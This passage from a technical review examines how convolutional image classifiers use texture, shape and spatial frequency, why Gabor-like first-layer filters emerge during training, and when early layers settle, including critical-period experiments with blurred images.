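where aᵢ(p) is the response of unit i at position p. Take a vertical-stripe unit with responses (3, 3, 0, 0) at four positions. If a horizontal-stripe unit has responses (2, 2, 0, 0), the two respond together and the entry for the pair is 12, as for hatching. If its responses are (0, 0, 2, 2), the stripes are in separate regions and the entry is 0. Shuffling the four positions in the same way for both units leaves either result unchanged, so the matrix keeps the combination of patterns and discards the layout.

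Leon Gatys and colleagues found in 2015 that a linear classifier could name objects from a trained network's Gram matrices almost as accurately as the network itself. This suggests that the spatial layout of a network's features adds little to recognizing ImageNet categories, although features in deep layers already contain some shape information.

### Texture bias in classifiers

Geirhos and colleagues tested how much a whole network depends on texture by changing the images. Removing boundary and texture units and measuring the loss of accuracy would test directly how much those units matter.

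The researchers used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and matches the texture statistics of another, including its Gram matrices. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories, they made 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people each saw the images briefly and chose a category. Four ImageNet classifiers labeled the same images. The percentages below count only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

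| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The same network design can also learn to favor shape over texture. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a random painting and trained ResNet-50 on the results. The share of its answers based on shape rose to 81%. The researchers concluded that ordinary training favors texture because texture is usually enough to identify an ImageNet object.

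Their tests of BagNets support that explanation. BagNets, designed by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, resemble ResNet-50, but each unit covers only a small patch of the image.

| Largest patch | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on painted versions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |

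Units in conv2d2 cover patches up to 19 pixels across, and patches of this size contain a lot of information about ImageNet categories. But the early units of InceptionV1 may extract much less of it than a BagNet, which processes each patch through many layers.

### Reliance on high and low frequencies

Fine textures and sharp outlines both consist mostly of high spatial frequencies, so relying on high frequencies is not the same as texture bias. In *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Abello, Hirata and Wang divided the frequencies in images into bands with equal energy, removed one band at a time from the test images, and measured the drop in accuracy. Without equal energy, removing a low band would usually reduce accuracy more simply because natural images have more energy at low frequencies.

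Low-frequency bands mattered most on 160-pixel ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals, while higher bands mattered more on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and a set of house numbers. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks showed similar patterns, so the dataset and image size had more effect than the architecture. Relative to how much each removal changed the pixels, removing the middle and high bands had the largest effect in every dataset. Abello and colleagues therefore preferred the term "mid-frequency" bias.

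More accurate networks appear to depend less on fine detail. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, analyzed more than 150 networks using heatmaps of the pixels that most influenced each decision. They scored a heatmap by its average frequency,

Λ = Σ Ē(ω) ω,

where Ē(ω) is the share of the heatmap's energy at frequency ω. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower scores. The measure is indirect, however, because it describes the heatmap and not the photograph. A smooth heatmap over a patch of fur would get a low score even if the network was using the individual hairs.

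Their second test used phase, which edges depend on. They swapped the phases of paired photographs and checked whether each network named the object that the phase came from. More accurate networks did so more often, but the best reached only about half of human performance. Networks that did well on this test also tended to prefer shape in the cue-conflict images.

### Local shape and texture since 2025

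*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputed the cue-conflict result. The transferred textures also contained color and pieces of outline, and they filled the background as well as the object. Participants in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking icons that showed object shapes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disturb overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 × 6 grid to disturb local shape as well, and a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges to reduce texture. They tested 20 people and a range of networks.

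| Observer | Cue suppressed | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | Texture | 80% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | Overall shape | 83% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | Local shape | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | Local shape | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | Local shape | 65% |
| People | Local shape | 76% |

In a 224-pixel image, the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. Shuffling them breaks up outlines at roughly the scale of the curve and boundary units in mixed3a and mixed3b. This is consistent with these units being important in older networks, but shuffling also adds straight borders between unrelated pieces, which boundary units may respond to.

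The comparison with texture is also uneven, because the tests suppressed texture less than shape. In checks by Burgert and colleagues, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the high-frequency energy, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 15% to 20% of the original edge structure by two measures. A stronger texture filter might have reduced accuracy further. The results are good evidence that older networks need local shape, but weaker evidence that they need it more than texture.

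In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the 2018 images were hard to recognize by either shape or texture. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet category, they identified the shape in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%. The usual score, shape bias, doesn't show such low accuracy, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

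Kim and colleagues built a new test with 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglasses, are recognizable by shape, and ten, such as brain coral, by texture. Each image contains only one of these cues, so a network does not have to choose between shape and texture. To check that the cues were clear, they had 88 people classify images from the old and new tests and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. For texture, kappa rose from 0.29 on the old images to 0.80 on the new ones.

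Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures in the new test, so they can use both cues. The higher figure for texture does not establish a preference, because the shape and texture sets contain different objects. Kim and colleagues also define texture more narrowly than Geirhos and colleagues did, as a pattern that stays recognizable in patches of several sizes. A short stretch of a bottle's outline could count as texture in the 2018 experiment and as local shape in the newer ones, so some of the disagreement is about how to distinguish texture from shape.

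## Explanations of why these first-layer filters appear, 2020–2026

Classifiers trained to name objects learn first-layer filters much like those that sparse coding and independent component analysis derive from photographs without labels. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Training may produce the filters because they help with recognition and so lower the loss. Convolution itself may make them likely, whatever the images contain. Or image statistics and gradient descent may together produce them for almost any task.

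These explanations lead to different predictions. If the filters appear because they help recognition, networks should perform worse without them and should not learn them when trained on meaningless labels. If they appear because of convolution, networks without convolution should not learn them.

### Waves and convolution

*Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (Hadji and Wildes, 2020) starts from the fact that convolving a filter with a wave that fills the image can change only the wave's strength and phase, not its frequency. For example, the filter (−1, 0, 1) turns the repeating pattern 10, 0, −10, 0 into 0, −20, 0, 20, which is the same wave at twice the strength, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Mathematicians call such waves the eigenfunctions of convolution.

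A Gabor filter is a wave multiplied by a Gaussian window, which confines the wave to one part of the image so that the filter can show where a pattern is. Hadji and Wildes argued that a set of these filters is the natural way for a convolutional layer to represent any input locally. Their argument does not depend on the images, the labels or the learning rule. In support, they cited 1986 simulations in which Ralph Linsker's layered network developed oriented filters from random noise.

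The argument applies to every convolutional layer, so Hadji and Wildes predicted oriented filters throughout a network. They fitted a Gabor-like function to every filter in AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, adjusting the function's frequency, direction and width. In AlexNet, the median root-mean-square error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in each later layer. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to a perfect filter produced an error of 0.04. The function fitted worst on filters that were flat or had no visible structure.

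The good fits in later layers are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of those filters have only 3 × 3 weights, and a function with an adjustable frequency, direction and width can approximate many grids of nine numbers. Hadji and Wildes reported no fits to untrained filters, which would have shown how often good fits occur by chance. The eigenfunction property also does not explain why gradient descent would produce windowed waves rather than filters that each copy a single pixel, since those can represent any patch too.

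Networks without convolution provide evidence against this explanation. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), Ingrosso and Goldt trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the whole input. Many units still learned localized receptive fields, with large weights in only one small region. Sparse coding without convolution had also produced oriented filters from separate image patches.

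### The energy profile

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested the first explanation, usefulness for recognition. To compare whole layers, they measured how strongly a layer's filters, taken together, respond to each principal component of the training patches. The components with the most variance are low-frequency waves. The energy profile is the list of values eᵢ given by

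eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²,

where wₖ is one of the layer's K filters and uᵢ is the i-th component, scaled to length 1. Suppose a patch has two pixels, with components (0.71, 0.71) for average brightness and (0.71, −0.71) for the difference. A layer with the filters (1, −1) and (1, 0) has the profile (0.5, 1.12), so it is more sensitive to differences than to overall brightness.

Chowers and Weiss trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The table gives the correlations between energy profiles.

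| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 with different starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG-11 with different numbers of first-layer units | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| VGG-11 with true labels and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG-11 after and before training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The untrained filters were about equally sensitive to all frequencies, while the trained ones were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies. This preference could well help recognition, since very fine detail is often noise and very gradual changes in brightness often come from lighting. However, the network learned nearly the same profile when every photograph had a random label. It could then only memorize the training set, and no features should be especially suited to arbitrary categories. The preference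 could still be useful in a broader sense, because memorizing photographs also requires telling them apart.

Chowers and Weiss also froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest of the network. For deep VGG networks on CIFAR-10, this barely changed the loss or accuracy on either training or validation images. But in 2014, Yosinski and colleagues had found that random first-layer filters reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a network similar to AlexNet.

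The sizes of the two first layers probably explain much of this difference. VGG-11 has 64 first-layer filters with 27 weights each. Before the ReLU, 64 random filters almost always preserve all 27 values in a patch, and later layers can recombine them. AlexNet has 96 filters with 363 weights each, so its first layer has to discard most of the information in a patch, and the choice of filters matters more. InceptionV1 is closer to AlexNet because it also has fewer filters (64) than weights per filter (147). The frozen-layer test is therefore good evidence that small filters do not need training, but it provides little evidence about large ones.

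### A formula for the profile

To explain why the profiles agree, Chowers and Weiss analyzed a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer and no ReLU, and its output is the sum of the filters' responses, averaged over the image. Their theorem assumes that:

- training uses gradient descent on the squared error, from small random weights with an average of zero;
- different patches in the same image are uncorrelated;
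- the labels are uncorrelated with each principal component of the patches;
- the number of training patches is very large.

The output of this network depends only on the average patch and the average filter, so every filter receives the same gradient. Let aᵢ be the amount of component i in the average filter. Apart from constant factors, each training step changes it to

(1 − ηλᵢ²) aᵢ + ηbᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, λᵢ is the typical size of component i in the patches, and bᵢ is the average product of that component and the label. Starting from zero, t steps give

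aᵢ = bᵢ [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ] / λᵢ².

If the labels have nothing to do with the patches, bᵢ should average out to zero. But any finite training set contains small chance correlations, and their typical size is proportional to λᵢ. Replacing bᵢ with λᵢ gives the formula for the energy profile:

eᵢ ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / λᵢ.

With η = 0.005, the formula gives these values for a strong, a medium and a weak component:

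| Training steps | λ = 10 (low frequency) | λ = 1 (intermediate) | λ = 0.1 (high frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |

The filters first become sensitive to low frequencies, whose strong components produce large gradients. That sensitivity soon stops growing, while sensitivity to higher frequencies continues to increase. After 100 steps, sensitivity peaks at middle frequencies, as it does in real networks. With unlimited training, it becomes inversely proportional to the strength of each component, which is the whitening that Atick and Redlich had proposed for the retina. Here, whitening results from reducing classification error, without any term in the loss that rewards it.

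As the dataset grows, the expected size of each chance correlation and the spread around it shrink at the same rate, so the spread remains about three-quarters of the expected size. This weakens the step in the proof where Chowers and Weiss argued that, with enough data, the size of each correlation is close to its expected value. The formula therefore describes a typical profile over many sets of random labels more reliably than the profile from a single training run.

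### Tests of the formula

Real classifiers have many layers, ReLUs and a different loss, so the formula might not have applied to them. Chowers and Weiss fixed the learning rate and searched for the number of steps t that best matched each trained network. The average correlation between the formula and the measured profile was 0.90 for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for VGG-11 trained on only two CIFAR-10 categories, such as dogs and cats. For untrained filters it was about 0.1.

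These are good fits for a formula with one adjustable number. However, changing t moves the peak, and correlation doesn't depend on the curve's overall height, so the fit mainly confirms the profile's shape. The best-fitting t may also differ from the number of steps used to train the network.

The theory also predicts that trained filters remove some of the correlation between neighboring positions. In the original images, the RGB values of pixels ten positions apart had a correlation above 0.5. Random filters left this correlation almost unchanged, while trained filters reduced it to about 0.2, compared with zero for perfect whitening.

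Chowers and Weiss then relabeled the CIFAR-10 images by their energy in one principal component, sorting them into ten equal categories from lowest to highest. When they used the fifteenth of the 27 components, the profiles for these labels and for random labels were no longer correlated. A task can therefore change the filters if its labels depend strongly enough on simple patch statistics. Ordinary categories apparently do not depend on them that strongly, since their correlations with patch energy were close to zero in CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet categories.

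This experiment also shows a limit of the linear model. Energy ignores sign, so patches with values of 3 and −3 along a component have the same energy. Labels based on energy can therefore be uncorrelated with the component's signed value, and the theorem would then predict no change. The real network responded to the relationship between energy and labels, which the linear network could not use.

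In another experiment, they kept the labels unchanged and multiplied one component by a constant in every patch. The network's profile changed as the formula predicted, for both true and random labels. Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence than the original fits because they tested causes directly.

### Different filters with the same profile

The energy profile does not determine what the individual filters look like. For two-pixel patches, the single-pixel filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the profile (0.71, 0.71). The filters (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which measure average brightness and difference, have exactly the same profile. In general, if the rows of a matrix W are the filters, then

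eᵢ² = uᵢᵀ (WᵀW) uᵢ / K.

Replacing W with QW for any rotation Q leaves this profile unchanged, as it does the whitening condition. A layer of localized edge filters can therefore have the same profile as a layer of waves that cover the whole patch. The theory explains which frequencies the first layer responds to, but not why its filters are localized or why each prefers one orientation. The linear network would not form a family of filters at all, because every filter receives the same updates.

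Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that the covariance matrix of trained first-layer weights has the same principal directions as that of the data. The proof assumes random labels, Gaussian inputs and starting weights with no preferred direction. Under these assumptions, only the data distinguishes one direction from another, so the average result of training can differ between two directions only if the data does.

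This leaves open how strongly the weights use each direction. In experiments, the strength first rose and then fell as the variance of the data in that direction increased. Maennel and colleagues suggested that high variance speeds up learning, but that very strong components would dominate the others, so training limits them. They did not determine the exact shape of this relationship, which the formula from Chowers and Weiss later approximated.

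Maennel and colleagues also tested whether these statistics are useful. They first trained a small convolutional network on randomly labeled CIFAR-10 images, which made it learn a second set of images faster. Drawing new random filters with the same covariance as the trained ones gave almost the same benefit. They then built the starting filters of a network with three convolutional layers directly from data statistics. After 100 steps of training on real labels, test accuracy was 40% with all three layers initialized this way and 31% with ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the accuracies were 56% and 53%. Suitable covariance alone can thus speed up early training, even if none of the filters is an edge detector.

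### Gradients and the role of labels

Another line of research gives the task a larger role. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced it for fully connected networks in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, extended it to convolution. They proposed that after training,

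WᵀW ∝ Σ g gᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to one patch, and the sum runs over all patches and training images. The right-hand side is the average gradient outer product, apart from a constant factor. It is largest in the directions where a small change to a patch changes the output most. For example, if the output depends only on the difference between two pixels, every gradient is a multiple of (1, −1), and so is the filter that the rule predicts.

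In AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models trained on ImageNet, the correlation between the two sides was above 0.9 for most layers, and it was lower before training. Beaglehole and colleagues also proved the relationship for one step of gradient descent, starting from zero weights and under certain conditions on the rest of the network.

They then used the rule to learn features without a neural network. They started with a kernel machine, which makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between images. After fitting it to the training set, they computed the gradient outer product, used it to reweight the patches, and repeated the process. The strongest directions learned from photographs of house numbers resembled edge detectors and also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. Many of those learned from CIFAR-10 resembled Gabor filters at various orientations.

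Beaglehole and colleagues concluded that edge detectors come from the task, not from a particular architecture. Their experiment shows that edge detectors can appear without backpropagation through a deep network. But their kernels compared images patch by patch, as convolution does, so the method still shared an important part of the architecture. Because the rule computes gradients from a predictor that has already learned the task, it explains how a network's sensitivities relate to its filters, but not why the network becomes sensitive to edges. It also predicts only WᵀW, so it has the same rotation problem as the energy profile.

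Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, described how labels could select directions from the beginning of training. For a network with very small starting weights, they showed that early learning in each layer depends largely on the matrix

C = (1/n) Σ y z zᵀ,

where z is the layer's input, y is the label and n is the number of examples. For convolutional layers, z is a patch and the average also runs over positions. With two equally common categories labeled 1 and −1, C is half the difference between their average zzᵀ matrices. If photographs in one category contain more vertical stripes and those in the other more horizontal ones, the layer will favor both kinds of stripe.

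This could explain why sorting images by patch energy changed the profiles in Chowers and Weiss's experiment, since the sorting creates such a difference between categories. Dandi and colleagues turned their theory into an algorithm that learns one layer at a time. It outperformed layer-by-layer gradient descent at separating CIFAR-10 animals from vehicles when data and training time were limited. It also found structured filters. However, the theory covers early training, and each unit receives a random mixture of the selected directions, so the theory does not predict the shapes of individual filters either.

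### From waves to localized filters

Localized receptive fields depend on the higher-order statistics of images, which describe relationships among more than two pixels at a time. Ingrosso and Goldt showed this by replacing their artificial images with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance within each category. The network classified these inputs only slightly less accurately, but its receptive fields were no longer localized.

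In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) measured the excess kurtosis of first-layer outputs in three ImageNet classifiers. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and positive when most values are near zero and a few are very large. For outputs s with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it is the average of s⁴ minus 3. In all three networks, it started near zero and rose sharply as the Gabor filters formed. AlexNet's filters also resembled the independent components of image patches but not the principal components.

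This timing suggests that training finds some of the same structure as independent component analysis, but it does not prove that the two work in the same way. According to *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* (2016), many different learning methods produce similar receptive fields from the same images. A filter's shape is therefore weak evidence about the method that produced it.

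Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived equations for a single ReLU unit that learns to distinguish fine patterns from coarse ones in artificial, one-dimensional signals. When the values at each position clustered near two extremes, which gives negative excess kurtosis, large weights grew faster than small ones and one region came to dominate. The equations predicted the exact location of this region in 26 of 28 runs. When the excess kurtosis was strongly positive, the unit learned a wave instead. Independent component analysis, by contrast, found localized filters in data with positive excess kurtosis.

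Lufkin and colleagues also proved that a broad class of non-Gaussian data leads to waves, even when the unit's input sum has infinite kurtosis. High output kurtosis therefore cannot fully explain localization. Their model does not produce preferences for orientation or phase, and they did not test it on photographs.

First-layer filters may become oriented partly because there are several of them, so different filters can respond to different orientations. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, placed a layer with a single 11 × 11 filter before a layer with 64 filters and trained the network on grayscale CIFAR-10 images. The single filter became round, with a center and an opposing surround, while many filters in the next layer resembled Gabor filters. A single oriented filter would have weakened edges at other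 orientations before they reached the rest of the network.

It is also unclear how ordinary training finds higher-order structure so quickly. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt studied artificial data in which one direction in d-dimensional noise was non-Gaussian. Gradient descent that used each example once needed roughly d³ examples to find that direction. For an 11 × 11 color filter, d is 363 and d³ is about 48 million. FastICA, a standard algorithm for independent component analysis, needed about d⁴ examples on artificial data but made progress on ImageNet patches with only 2d².

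In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) found a possible reason these filters appear. They separated the amplitudes of the waves in an image, which set its pairwise correlations, from the phases, on which edges depend. They then trained a small network to distinguish photographs of cotton from lace. Early in training, swapping the phases between the two textures did not affect the network's performance, which showed that it relied on amplitudes. Later, the swap reduced performance, so the network had begun to use phases.

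For artificial data with N inputs and all frequencies equally strong, they proved that learning from phases alone takes about N³ examples. If the amplitudes fall with frequency, as in photographs, the number of examples can be nearly proportional to N. Experiments with deep convolutional networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 also showed an interaction between amplitudes and phases. The pairwise statistics that explain the energy profile may therefore also help a network learn about edges, even when they provide no information about the category.

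This theory still does not produce a Gabor filter. The artificial data differ from noise only in the phase of one frequency, so the network has to learn a pair of waves that extend across the whole input. In 2025, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt had called it an open challenge to create artificial data from which a network learns both localized and oriented filters.

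## When early features form during training

The theories of first-layer filters predict that sensitivity shifts from low to high frequencies during training. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, likewise found that weights converge faster along the larger principal components. These results come from linear models, but *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a network with nonlinear units behaves almost like a linear one early in training.

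Experiments on timing have mostly compared whole layers. Researchers often summarize the results by saying that early layers learn first, which can mean that these layers change fastest, that they reach their final form first, or that later features cannot form without them. These claims are independent. For example, if one layer's weights start at a distance of 2 from their final values and move 0.5 closer in each epoch (a full pass through the training images), they finish after 4 epochs. If another layer's weights start at a distance of 40 and move 1 closer in each epoch, they change faster but finish after 40. We cannot tell from these speeds and finishing times whether one layer's features could have formed without the other's.

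### Which layers settle first

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network on ImageNet for 70 epochs and took snapshots of randomly chosen units at eight points between epochs 1 and 64. Each snapshot showed the structure in whichever training photograph activated the unit most strongly. Units in the lower layers settled within a few epochs, but those in the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50 epochs. One epoch was about 10,000 training steps, so even the lower layers may have needed tens of thousands of steps.

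Zeiler and Fergus judged by eye when features formed. Their method can also exaggerate late changes, because a unit's snapshot shifts abruptly when a different photograph starts to activate it most strongly, even if the unit's weights have barely changed.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, measured the similarity between each layer during training and the same layer at the end. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, treats a unit as a list of its responses to many images. It has three steps:

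1. For each version of the layer, keep the combinations of units that account for 99% of the variance in its responses.
2. Find pairs of combinations, one from each version, whose responses correlate as strongly as possible.
3. Average the correlations to get a single similarity score.

In a plain convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, layers near the input approached their final versions first. The very top layers were an exception.

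Raghu and colleagues then proposed Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one by one from the bottom up. In a ten-layer network trained for 100 epochs, the first layer would stop changing after epoch 10, the second after epoch 20, and so on. This saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images. The lower layers therefore did not need to keep changing while the upper ones finished training.

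The similarity score can show when the information in a layer stops changing, but not when its Gabor or color-contrast units appear. For example, if two units output a and b at one checkpoint and a + b and a − b at the end of training, the score is 1, although both units now respond to something different. An untrained first layer with many small filters might already score highly, because random filters can preserve nearly all the information in an image patch.

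Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that layers near the input tend to converge before deeper ones. They attributed this to flatter minima, where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss and the gradient stays similar from one step to the next.

They also reported that the shallower layers tend to learn the low-frequency parts of the target function. Frequency here means how quickly the network's output should change as its input changes, which differs from spatial frequency within an image. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, studied both kinds and found that image classifiers learn low-frequency functions first. Neither result shows that coarse edge filters form before fine ones.

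Together, these studies are good evidence that the early layers of convolutional classifiers usually reach their final form first.

### Whether early layers change fastest

There is no similar rule for how quickly early layers learn. The gradient can shrink as it passes back to the first layers. *Layer-Specific Adaptive Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (Singh, De and colleagues, 2015) described the resulting slow learning near the input and proposed a separate learning rate for each layer. The OpenAI team suspected the same problem in InceptionV1, whose conv2d0 filters are unusually messy.

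Normalization affects how fast layers change relative to one another. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (2023) compares layers by their effective learning rates, which account for the size of the weights. It proves that in a model of networks with normalization, these rates become equal across layers if the learning rate stays constant, even when the gradients initially differ greatly. Which layer changes fastest therefore depends on the network's design and training.

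### The first few thousand steps

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) recorded the first 4,000 steps (10 epochs) of training a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10.

| Steps | Changes in the network |
|---|---|
| First 10 or so | Very large gradients; many weights changed sign |
| Up to about 500 | Accuracy and weight sizes rose quickly; gradients reached a minimum near step 200, then leveled off |
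| 500 to 4,000 | The same trends continued more slowly |

Accuracy was 55% after 400 steps and almost 80% after 2,000, compared with 91.5% at the end of training.

To find out how much the first steps mattered, Frankle and colleagues trained the network fully, removed the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the others to their values from an earlier step and trained again. They repeated this until few weights remained. With 16.8% of its weights, the network could match its original accuracy if those weights were reset to their values from step 500 or later. Resetting them to their random starting values worked less well. Shuffling the step-500 weights within each layer removed the advantage of resetting to that step, which suggests that the weights had already formed a useful arrangement by then.

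They then tried to replace these 500 steps with other kinds of training.

| Initial training | As useful as 500 ordinary steps? |
|---|---|
| Random labels | No; more than 10 epochs reduced later accuracy |
| Predicting how far each image had been rotated, without category labels | Yes, after 40 epochs |
| Blurred images with correct labels | Yes, after 40 epochs |
| Blurred images and rotation prediction | No, although it worked for a VGG network |

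Since 500 steps are only 1.25 epochs, the successful substitutes took 32 times as long. Category labels were not essential, but they made learning much faster. Random labels failed, even though Chowers and Weiss found that they produce nearly the same first-layer energy profile as true ones. The useful changes in the first 500 steps therefore probably involve more than the first layer's frequency preferences. Frankle and colleagues measured the whole network, so their results do not show which layers' changes were useful.

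Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, collected trained filters from hundreds of networks. They also saved the weights of a nine-layer residual network at random initialization and every 10 epochs as it trained on CIFAR-10. They described each 3 × 3 filter as a mixture of nine basic patterns found by principal component analysis.

At the start of training, the amount of each pattern followed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The distributions then shifted. The spread of the main patterns stayed about the same while that of the minor ones shrank, so the filters came to vary mostly along a few patterns. The checkpoints are too far apart to show when early filters form, because the whole period that Frankle and colleagues studied would fall between the first two. The analysis also combined filters from different layers.

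### Blurred images and critical periods

In animals, a critical period is a stage of early development when a sensory problem can cause permanent harm. Children with cataracts, for example, may never regain normal vision in the affected eye if surgery comes too late. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested whether artificial networks have similar periods.

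Achille and colleagues trained All-CNN, a network made almost entirely of convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarged it again. This removes most patterns that repeat more often than every eight pixels. A 3 × 3 filter covers less than half a cycle of what remains, so most patches look like a flat area or a gentle slope. They switched each version of the network to sharp images after a different number of epochs, then trained it for another 160, so every version had the same amount of training on sharp images.

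If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times the normal rate. In another experiment, the images were blurred for 40 epochs at different stages of training. The damage was greatest around epoch 30, while late blurring had little or no effect.

The effect remained when Achille and colleagues kept the learning rate constant. The rate had previously fallen by 3% per epoch, to about 5% of its initial value after 100 epochs, so the network might have been learning too slowly to recover. They also found the effect in a residual network and in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. Adding convolutional layers made the damage worse.

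Other kinds of disruption were less harmful:

| Change during early training | Lasting damage |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Severe |
| Random noise instead of images | Milder |
| Images turned upside down | Little or none |
| Category labels swapped | Little or none |

An upside-down photograph still contains edges and fine texture, so early filters learned from it should remain useful. Noise contains no information about photographs, but Achille and colleagues suggested that blur is worse because it trains the network for images without fine detail.

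To locate the damage, they used Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights. They summarized it as

tr(F) = average of ‖∇w log p(y|x)‖²,

where x is an image, y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and ∇w is the gradient with respect to the weights. In normal training, this value rose quickly and then fell, even as accuracy continued to improve slowly. Sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve.

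Without blur, the predictions depended most on the weights in layers 3 to 5. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, they depended more on layers 6 and 7, even once training returned to sharp images. The lowest layers were "virtually untouched", so the results do not support the explanation that early blur permanently prevents the first layer from learning edge filters.

But Fisher information measures how much a layer's weights matter, not what its filters look like, so the lowest filters could still have changed. Units in this network's middle layers (3 to 5, counting from the input) also have small receptive fields, 7 to 15 pixels wide, which is within the range covered by InceptionV1's first three layers. The blur may therefore have impaired units for edges, corners and textures even though it spared the first layer.

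The results resemble those of experiments in which researchers deprived kittens of vision in one eye. Longer deprivation from birth caused a greater loss of visual acuity, and 10 to 12 days of deprivation had the greatest effect at a particular age. The retina, the lateral geniculate nucleus and higher visual areas changed relatively little, while V1 changed most. Achille and colleagues compared V1 to the middle layers of their network. The comparison is loose, because an epoch of training doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days in a kitten's life, and the network had no second eye to take over.

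Biologists usually explain critical periods by chemical processes that control how easily connections between cells can change. Artificial networks have no such processes, but Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, reported critical periods even in networks without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU. Learning itself may therefore be enough to produce a critical period.

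Frankle and colleagues succeeded with 40 epochs of blur, which may still be consistent with these results. They used a different network, and 40 epochs is at the lower end of the range where the damage began. They also compared pruned networks with each other instead of measuring how much accuracy a full network lost.

### Following units and features over time

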